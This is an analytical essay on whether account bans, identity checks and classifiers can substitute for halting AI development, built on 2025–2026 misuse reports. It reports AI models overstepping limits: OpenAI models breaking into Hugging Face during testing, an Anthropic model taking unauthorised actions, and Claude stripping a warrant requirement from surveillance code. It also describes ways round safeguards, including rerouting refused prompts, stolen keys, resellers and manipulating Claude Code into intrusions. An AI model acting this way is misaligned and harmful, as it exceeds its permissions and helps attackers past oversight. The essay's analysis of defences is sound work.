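# Account bans, customer identity checks and classifiers as an alternative to halting AI development after misuse

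## The three controls, the halt, and what a substitute would have to do

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has three main ways to control who uses it and which requests it answers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the company to establish who a customer is, before or during service. A classifier automatically screens requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. An account ban removes a user or an organisation from the service. Developers rely on these access controls when people use AI for fraud, hacking or weapons work. Some people argue that such misuse calls instead for a halt, meaning an end to the training of frontier models more capable than any that exist today.

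A case from 2026 shows the choice in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group ran several copies of Claude side by side, much like a small engineering team. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners. It also kept building stronger models, and its *Covered Models* lists new releases in June, August and November 2026.

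Anthropic had raised the question a year earlier in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It asked why it should keep developing models that attackers can use in this way, and answered that the same abilities are crucial for cyber defence. That is a reason to want capable models, but it doesn't establish whether bans and filters keep attackers from using them.

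### Where each control acts

KYC is the first of the three controls to apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on controlling access to computing power, defines it as verifying a client's identity and intent before granting access to sensitive services. Identity is easier to verify than intent. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie, but only for a few uses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has stricter checks for security researchers in its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for ordinary accounts. These researchers must pass a government ID check and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, have also needed a login credential stored on a physical device since September 1,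 2026. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access.

An identity check works only if the name is true and the person who passed the check is the one using the account. Resellers defeat the check by passing their customers' requests to a model through accounts in their own or false names, so the developer sees one customer where there may be dozens. Theft also defeats it. One politically motivated hacking campaign in Anthropic's report ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model. The identities on file were presumably genuine but belonged to the victims.

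Classifiers act on each request, alongside the model's own training to refuse. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests.) A classifier can act only on requests it recognises as dangerous, and much dangerous work does not look dangerous. A buyer for Russian defence customers used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which was mundane on its own.

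Biology is harder still because so much of its knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus. A request for help with a different application, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, got past the classifier, and Claude drafted the application from hypothesis to statistics in about an hour. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune response is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen those genes. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow the beneficial uses of highly technical dual-use work while preventing the harmful ones, and that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer such capabilities. This conclusion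 is easier to believe because a company has little reason to understate how well its own filters work.

Bans come last of the three controls. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that investigators detect and examine suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, and then improve the safeguards and share what they learned. This work depends on records. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their requests, so misuse through their accounts leaves little to investigate. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. For this reason, since June 9, 2026, the company has by default kept requests and answers for 30 days when customers use its strongest models. It lets some eligible businesses use the public versions of these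 models without retention for a limited time. The live filters still run on their traffic, but investigators have fewer past records to examine.

The controls also support one another. The blocked chikungunya request led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Refusing the request without investigating would not have revealed the platform.

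All three controls work only when the model runs where its developer can monitor it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's service, so the developer has no account to ban and no customer to check, and users can leave out any filter. A closed model's capabilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic reports that when another laboratory distils Claude, dangerous capabilities can carry over but its safeguards do not.

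### Withholding a model, and two kinds of halt

Public debate often confuses three ways of holding back. The mildest is withholding, which keeps an existing model off the market or limits it to selected users while development continues. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a model class called Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company first judged no existing safeguards sufficient and admitted only a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later. The public version, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Withholding of this kind is an access control applied to a whole model. It gives developers time to build filters but does not stop the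 next model from being developed.

A halt stops training, and a single developer can do that alone. OpenAI came close in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in late September, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

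These pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its training and later resume it. They are weaker precedents for a halt over misuse, because customers did not cause them. OpenAI paused after its own models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and after early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the highest risk level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic paused after two incidents, including one in which its model took unauthorised actions during a security test. Banning customers does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the developer's own laboratory, so the developers were not choosing between bans and a pause.

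A halt by all developers would need a way to bind competitors and check that they comply, which does not yet exist. Nolan describes an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down were a good first step and that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing.

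KYC is an access control when applied to people who use a model, but it could also help to enforce a halt if applied to people who train one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that cloud providers verify everyone who rents computing power on the scale that frontier training requires, and refuse those without approval. The same checks could then put a pause into effect, so KYC is not inherently an alternative to a halt.

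Access controls limit who can use existing capability, while a halt limits the development of new capability. If Anthropic had stopped all training on the day it found the group in Yemen, the group would still have had the model it was already using until somebody banned the group. But the ban does not limit what a stronger model might do for another group that nobody catches. The case for a halt over misuse therefore depends on a forecast that future models will give attackers much more uplift (how much more an actor can do with the AI than without it) and that controls will let enough of it through to matter.

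### Four tests of a substitute

For access controls to stand in for a halt, they would have to do well on four questions:

1. Do they stop the actor before serious harm?
2. Does the actor stay out?
3. Does the actor lack an equally good alternative?
4. Do the controls hold as models improve?

A quick response matters most against fast attacks. In one intrusion in Anthropic's report, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban the following week may protect later victims, but it would not help that one. Weapons programmes take longer, which leaves more time to intervene, but a ban can still come too late. The group in Yemen built an offline simulation toolkit before it lost its accounts, and the toolkit does not need Claude.

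Banned actors can return. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban. A developer would need to count returning actors to know whether its bans worked, because the number of accounts it bans measures only its own activity.

Even a permanent ban achieves little if the actor can switch to an equally good model. Switching to another model or provider is called displacement, and what matters is how much capability the actor loses by it. The same platform learned to use a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse. In a case that turned out better, a researcher planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals got help only from Claude's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. It later banned the researcher's account, but estimated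 that the uplift up to then was already limited, and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given.

The tests bear on the argument for a halt because the models are improving. Anthropic says that evaluations of its 2025 models put them well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. If a filter misses the same small share of requests from one model to the next, but each missed request is more useful to an attacker, the filter becomes less adequate. Developers may also improve their filters, so whether the filters remain adequate depends on whether they improve as fast as the models.

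Similar questions apply to a halt. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, an attacker can wait for the rivals' next model, which is another form of displacement.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophic ones

How much failure is tolerable depends on what happens when a control fails. With fraud, the total harm depends mostly on how much gets through. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. If a control stops nine such operations in ten, and the tenth does not grow to make up for the others, it prevents roughly nine tenths of the losses. The remaining fraud still harms people, but banks and police routinely deal with some fraud, and a developer that catches a scheme late can still prevent further losses.

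A biological attack does not average out in this way. If *n* groups each make one independent attempt, and each has a probability *p* of getting past the controls and succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a hundred groups, that is about 63 per cent if each has a one per cent chance, and almost 10 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Stopping 99 attempts in a hundred would be a great success against fraud but would probably still end in disaster if the attempts involved pandemic weapons.

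These figures are only an illustration, and the real probabilities are likely to be far lower. An actor who gets an answer from a model still needs the materials and skill to make a working pathogen, and the wish to use it. Anthropic does not consider its own biology cases a sign of imminent threats. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The possible harm is still on a different scale. The kind of bird flu in the researcher's plan has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, and it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person.

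The formula also shows why filters and bans work better together. A better classifier lowers *p*, and a lasting ban lowers the number of attempts a persistent actor can make. Because one miss could do so much harm in biology, it makes sense to accept more false alarms there than in fraud. The dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many harmless products. In biology, Anthropic has accepted that kind of overblocking, and Fable 5 went on sale with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use research questions.

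Hacking falls between the two. Victims of most intrusions lose money and data but recover. However, the criminals in Anthropic's report also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and claimed to have remote control over electric-car chargers in people's homes. A failure rate that is acceptable for theft from a shop's database may not be acceptable for attacks on a power grid.

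## What developers report about the accounts they banned

Developers' reports on people they have banned offer some evidence on whether bans come soon enough. OpenAI has published these reports since February 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish several a year. The reports include details that only the companies can see, such as what an attacker asked a model to do and whether the model complied. But the companies run the controls they are reporting on, and they choose which cases to describe.

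### How investigators build a case

A case often starts when software that scans accounts flags a suspicious pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that when requests are ambiguous, such as requests to translate a text or build a website, investigators look at how the actor behaves over time. Other cases start with a tip. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network in Kenya.

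Investigators then try to identify who is behind the account. This is easy when users identify themselves, as staff of Iranian propaganda institutions did. They hid their location to get access to Claude, then repeatedly told it their employers and roles. When the evidence is weaker, Anthropic states how confident it is. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, but low confidence that the people recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than its own officers.

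Outside evidence can support these judgements, and readers can check it without having to trust the developer alone. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same hotel wifi attacks that Anthropic traced to a Russian espionage group. Another banned user was developing a surveillance product that closely matched a company brochure, which Forbidden Stories journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023.

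After a ban, developers often share indicators (technical traces such as server addresses and account names) with other companies and sometimes with the authorities. They find it much harder to follow what the actor does elsewhere. Anthropic says it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation is live, so it relies on public sources to judge the effects. OpenAI likewise could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT.

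### A year of banned hackers

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, while most threat reports describe only a handful of cases. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but selected these because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing public catalogue of attackers' methods.

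Most of these people (560, or 67.3 per cent) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking into it. The balance shifted during the year, as use of AI for finding valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent and its use for phishing, deceptive messages that often give attackers their first way in, fell by 8.6 per cent. Using its own scoring system, Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second.

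Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That is plausible, since the models improved over the same period. But its investigators may also have got better at finding serious cases. The way cases were selected could have exaggerated the trend too, because an AI agent that works through a victim's network for hours leaves a longer record than somebody who asks for a phishing email. As agents became more common, more of the serious cases would have had enough detail to enter the sample, even if attackers as a group had not changed. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

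The study also found that an attacker's skill has become hard to judge from the outside. The least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. A better sign of danger was the software an attacker had built around the model, which let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into targets around the world. Claude ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole login details and made tactical decisions, with human input only at a few key moments. The group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk actors in the sample, but Anthropic's scoring system gave the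 campaign the maximum score of 100 because the model did so much by itself.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, so other defenders could not look for the same intruders or verify its claims. Other specialists doubted Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

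Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the first objection because it lists indicators for many of its cases. The second objection is harder to resolve because only Anthropic has the full record of what the model did. The maximum score doesn't resolve it either, because it comes from the company's own method.

### What attackers had done before the ban

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of the hacking cases, Anthropic banned the accounts after serious harm had occurred.

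One of them is a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and arms companies. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

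AI agents did much of the routine work in this operation. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents modified the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that automation has shifted that burden back onto the defenders.

The criminals were less selective about their targets but took more data. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. Another affiliate broke into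 a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic does not say when either group first misused Claude or when it banned them, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it reacted, but it was too late to prevent these thefts. The bans may well have spared other victims, because both groups were still active and relied on Claude for daily operations, though nobody can measure how many break-ins the bans prevented.

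In a case from Mali, the ban achieved less because the actor had already finished the product. An independent consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude for most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can also generate an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant requirement from that component at the consultant's request. The platform runs on the agency's own premises and uses local models instead of Claude, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

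Similarly, two Iranian security units lost 16 accounts between them, but one had already released a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that a member used to collect people's identities from social networks. Claude had refused explicit requests to profile people but had helped with much of the software used to profile them.

Anthropic caught another surveillance developer earlier in development. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, apparently for a commercial intelligence company called S2T. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the later stages against real people. A ban can prevent harm from a product if it comes before the product is ready. Once the software works without Claude, closing the account mostly prevents improvements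 to it.

### No misuse on the strongest models, with one exception

All but one of the misuse cases in the September report involved only Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception involved distillation of its Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

The lack of published cases is encouraging, but the safeguards may not be the only reason for it. Fable went on general sale only in mid-2026, while the report covers the period from December 2025, so attackers had much less time to misuse it. Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Some attackers may also have preferred cheaper models that already did what they needed, and investigators may not yet have found or finished every case from the summer. A few months without a published case is not enough to establish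 that the safeguards will hold.

The espionage, theft and surveillance in the report all involved models below Anthropic's top tier, and a halt to development would have left those models in use. But if these models can already support a national surveillance system, there is reason to worry about what a stronger model would allow if its safeguards failed.

### Influence operations that found few readers

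Anthropic's record looks better for influence operations, which use deception to shape public opinion. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six. The September report describes nine cases and rates eight of them.

| Operation | What it had made or built with Claude's help | Reach (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts posing as ordinary citizens | 1 |
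| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 invented news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Media staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of a real activist, and profiles of people in Iran | 2 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts in several languages | 3 |
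| Pro-Awami League network in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content and forged government documents | 4 |

Anthropic often sees such operations while their operators are still preparing material, whereas social media companies usually notice them only once the material is circulating. Anthropic says it intervened in several cases before the operation could build an audience.

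Low reach does not prove that the ban made the difference, though. The French agency's sites were already publishing coordinated articles on September 11, 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had well over two months to find readers. Most of its articles drew little visible response. A ban prevents harm only if the audience would otherwise have grown, and influence operations often fail without intervention.

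The operations with the widest reach used broadcasters that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a radio station that Wagner created in 2017 broadcast the material every day. In the ninth case, which has no single rating, people working for Russian state media used Claude to write and translate news. One of them prepared television captions and scripts, at least one of which went on air. The bans took away a fast way to write and translate, but the broadcasters kept their staff and audiences.

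OpenAI uses the same scale, so its ratings can show how reach has changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) rated none of the five operations higher than two. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave a one to Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices and criticised American tariffs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an elaborate fake research institute that appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

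Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that two cases from October 2026 were the first campaigns OpenAI had considered high-impact. OpenAI gave a Russian operation in Latin America a five and an Iranian one a four. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre and spread false stories, including a fake audio clip in which a water company employee in Bolivia claimed that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, though few readers commented on them.

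The bans came too late to prevent any of this, but AI was only part of the reason the campaigns succeeded. The research centre had employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own original research. The Iranian articles reached readers because editors accepted them. Even with much better AI than in 2024, the operators still depended on people and institutions that the public trusted.

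### Do attackers still only work faster?

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, and it concluded that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. In its hacking cases it saw no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers, for example, used ChatGPT mainly to write phishing messages and fix its tools. The models refused openly malicious requests, but attackers still got help with code that also has legitimate uses.

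OpenAI judged novelty by whether the attackers could have found the same help in public sources. By that test, a model that explains a textbook method adds nothing new, but it may still greatly help an actor who could not have understood the textbook or would have needed ten colleagues to apply it. Uplift depends on what a particular actor could do before, so OpenAI's finding was compatible with considerable uplift even in 2025.

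The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a series by Google's threat intelligence group, soon cast doubt on this finding. In November 2025, it reported that attackers no longer used AI only for productivity gains. They had begun to deploy malware that uses AI and changes its behaviour while it runs.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more important case. Google identified what it believes was the first zero-day exploit built with AI that an attacker had used. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A criminal group planned to use this one widely to get around two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, though the group would still have needed valid login details. Google told the maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack.

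Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It has high confidence in this inference but does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini. In the same edition, Google reports that attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary people do, and that AI had not produced a breakthrough for influence operations.

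Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case in the report, a lone French-speaking activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 European political and media targets. Claude had helped the activist develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The activist then built a site where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of records.

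Yet Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. This is consistent with the zero-days, because a newly discovered flaw can belong to a familiar type. The biggest change was that one person could run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

Google's later reports describe the same trend. One from September 2026, covered in Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), describes how criminals and states automate and scale their attacks. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing shift from basic prompting to groups of autonomous AI agents, and concludes that such activity has crossed a significant threshold.

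OpenAI's 2026 reports barely retest its finding on hacking because they mostly cover other harms. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are mainly scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces that report, repeats that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the company acted in August against a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, which are also old crimes.

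The 2025 finding still holds in a narrow sense, because most attackers use AI for familiar kinds of attack. But it no longer supports the inference that misuse adds little harm. Speed and scale are a large part of the harm when a criminal can empty databases across dozens of companies in a day and a half. Using AI to discover zero-days also gives attackers more than speed, at least if they could not have found the flaws themselves.

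### What published cases cannot measure

Threat reports can only include misuse that somebody noticed. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with a tip from outside, which suggests that its own systems had missed them until then. If Google is right that the criminals behind the zero-day in its May report used a model other than Gemini, it had no account of theirs to inspect and learned of the AI's role only by studying the finished code. These cases show that some misuse escapes a developer's monitoring, but not how much.

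The reports also don't give the figures needed to calculate a rate of misuse. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for hacking, and the share that rose from 33 to 56 per cent is a share of those 832. Neither figure can be used to estimate how common hacking is among Claude's users or whether it is growing.

OpenAI has attempted one such comparison. In October 2025 it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to carry them out. The true ratio is probably lower, because scammers have a reason to hide what they are doing, unlike people who ask whether a text message is a scam.

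It is even harder to estimate how much harm would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters had already carried out large data thefts, and Russian intelligence services had spied on Ukraine, long before either could use Claude, so some of the harm in these cases would surely have happened anyway. Anthropic tries to assess uplift by looking at how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. This is informative for an operation in which agents did nearly all the work in 34 hours, but there is no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI over the same period. The attackers might also have used another company's model if Anthropic had blocked them from the start.

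Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Readers who took them as representative would overestimate how sophisticated the average banned user is, and would learn little about the ordinary fraud and harassment that may make up much of the total.

The companies' interests could bias which cases they publish, in either direction, though this doesn't make the findings false. A dramatic case that ends in a ban makes the developer look vigilant and its model look powerful. A company has less reason to publish a case in which it missed the warning signs for months. Google promoted its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also advertises its security products. OpenAI's June report concerned campaigns against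 American data centres and against OpenAI itself, and presented them as attacks on "democratic AI".

Anthropic publishes some of its failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but on a further attempt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another, it complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Disclosing these failures makes the reports more credible, though readers can't know how many similar cases remain unpublished.

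Developers could answer some of these questions without revealing anything useful to attackers. They could publish how many accounts they ban for each type of misuse, and the share of cases they learned about from outsiders. The most useful figure would be the time between the first misuse and the ban for every banned account, not only selected cases. It would show how often a ban comes within hours, which might stop a data theft, and how often it takes weeks.

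## Whether banned users come back, and what identity checks add

A quick ban protects people only while the banned user stays out. The best-documented case of a banned user returning is the research platform behind the chikungunya grant application, because Anthropic kept tracking the platform after closing its accounts.

### A platform that returned within days

Many of the scientists who used the platform were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developers evaded Anthropic's regional block by sending traffic through servers in the United States. They also used a service with a zero-data-retention contract, under which Anthropic stores no requests, which hid what the scientists were asking. The developers separately used Claude to build the platform, through resellers and accounts in invented names.

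Anthropic's classifier blocked the request and appears to have caught every exchange about the grant application. Investigators still looked further because the researchers in charge, who appeared from the application to be civilians, planned to do the experiments at a military research institute.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had connected with the platform. It worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with the other AI companies affected and with government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names. The scientists kept accessing Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

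The developers treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance for their customers. They had already built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the ban, they reworked the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Their test of the new version failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

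The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit papers or other written results that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The classifier had already stopped Claude from helping the platform with the grant application, so the ban wasn't needed for that. A lasting ban would have taken away the programming help that kept the platform running and the editing that helped the scientists present their work, but the operator and the scientists kept or quickly recovered both. Anthropic learned from the operator's return how the platform had changed and that the research was still going on. If everyone involved had moved to another company's models, Anthropic would probably have learned neither.

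This is one case, and probably not typical. The operator had customers to keep and developers who could rebuild the service, so it had more reason to return than someone who lost an account over a few forbidden requests. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, almost 8,000 a day, and presumably few of the people behind them ran an operation like this one.

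The total number of bans doesn't show how many people Anthropic banned, because one returning actor can account for thousands of them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to distillation by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### New names, resellers and stolen keys

The simplest way for a banned user to return is to open an account in another name, which is easy if the developer asks only for an email address and a means of payment. The operator of the virology platform did this, and so, it seems, did the reseller whose customer had Claude draft the grant application on the smallpox family of viruses. Anthropic found that somebody had created the reseller's account from a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and traced its logins to servers shared with a banned account farm. The studio behind the fake dating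 personas used many throwaway organisations, as well as accounts held by its own employees.

Developers can sometimes recognise a returning user by details that haven't changed, such as the servers they use. To counter distillation, Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of the organisation's accounts together. Recognising a banned user is harder when they buy access from a reseller, because the accounts and servers then belong to somebody else.

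The reseller in the smallpox-family case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A pattern that would stand out in one person's history is easy to miss when many customers' messages are mixed together. Banning the reseller cuts off all its customers, including any harmless ones, but the customers can go to another reseller without dealing with Anthropic.

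Buying access from a reseller is risky. Anthropic found that a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, which it calls GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model. The group also stole its customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. Some resellers save conversations and sell them to AI laboratories. A hacker or a weapons researcher has good reason to fear being defrauded or recorded, but the trade continues, perhaps because people in unsupported countries have few other ways to use Claude.

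Stolen API keys let a banned person return without opening an account. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 political and media organisations, relied on them for a month. The activist collected keys that customers had left exposed and switched between them, which mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' owners. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform alone. One of the ShinyHunters criminals used a single stolen key for roughly three weeks.

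An account ban is a poor answer to this kind of theft because the account belongs to a real customer. The developer has to cancel the key and warn the owner, whose software may stop working until it has a new one. The thief can switch to another key. Quicker detection would still help, since three weeks is a long time for two users to share one key for such different purposes. The owner may be better placed than the developer to notice, because the owner knows what its software should be doing and pays the bill.

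GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian-speaking actor, tried to use this kind of theft to reach a model that was not yet on sale. The actor had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and in one intrusion took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The actor then broke into a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing and stole the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The actor used similar methods to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

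GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers and the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems. An ordinary customer's key presumably works only for models that customer is allowed to use. If so, limiting a model to a few organisations greatly reduces the number of keys worth stealing, although it makes each of those keys more valuable.

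### From occasional ID checks to a short list of organisations

The lightest form of KYC checks only suspicious accounts, so most customers never have to show a document. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, its systems can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. But this misses actors who raise no suspicion, and those who are flagged can abandon the account and open another. The check is also weak against stolen keys, because the request for identification may go to the genuine customer, who will pass.

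Anthropic also requires verification for certain capabilities, whether or not the user looks suspicious. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the checks. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs, which should make it harder to pass with a copied document. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

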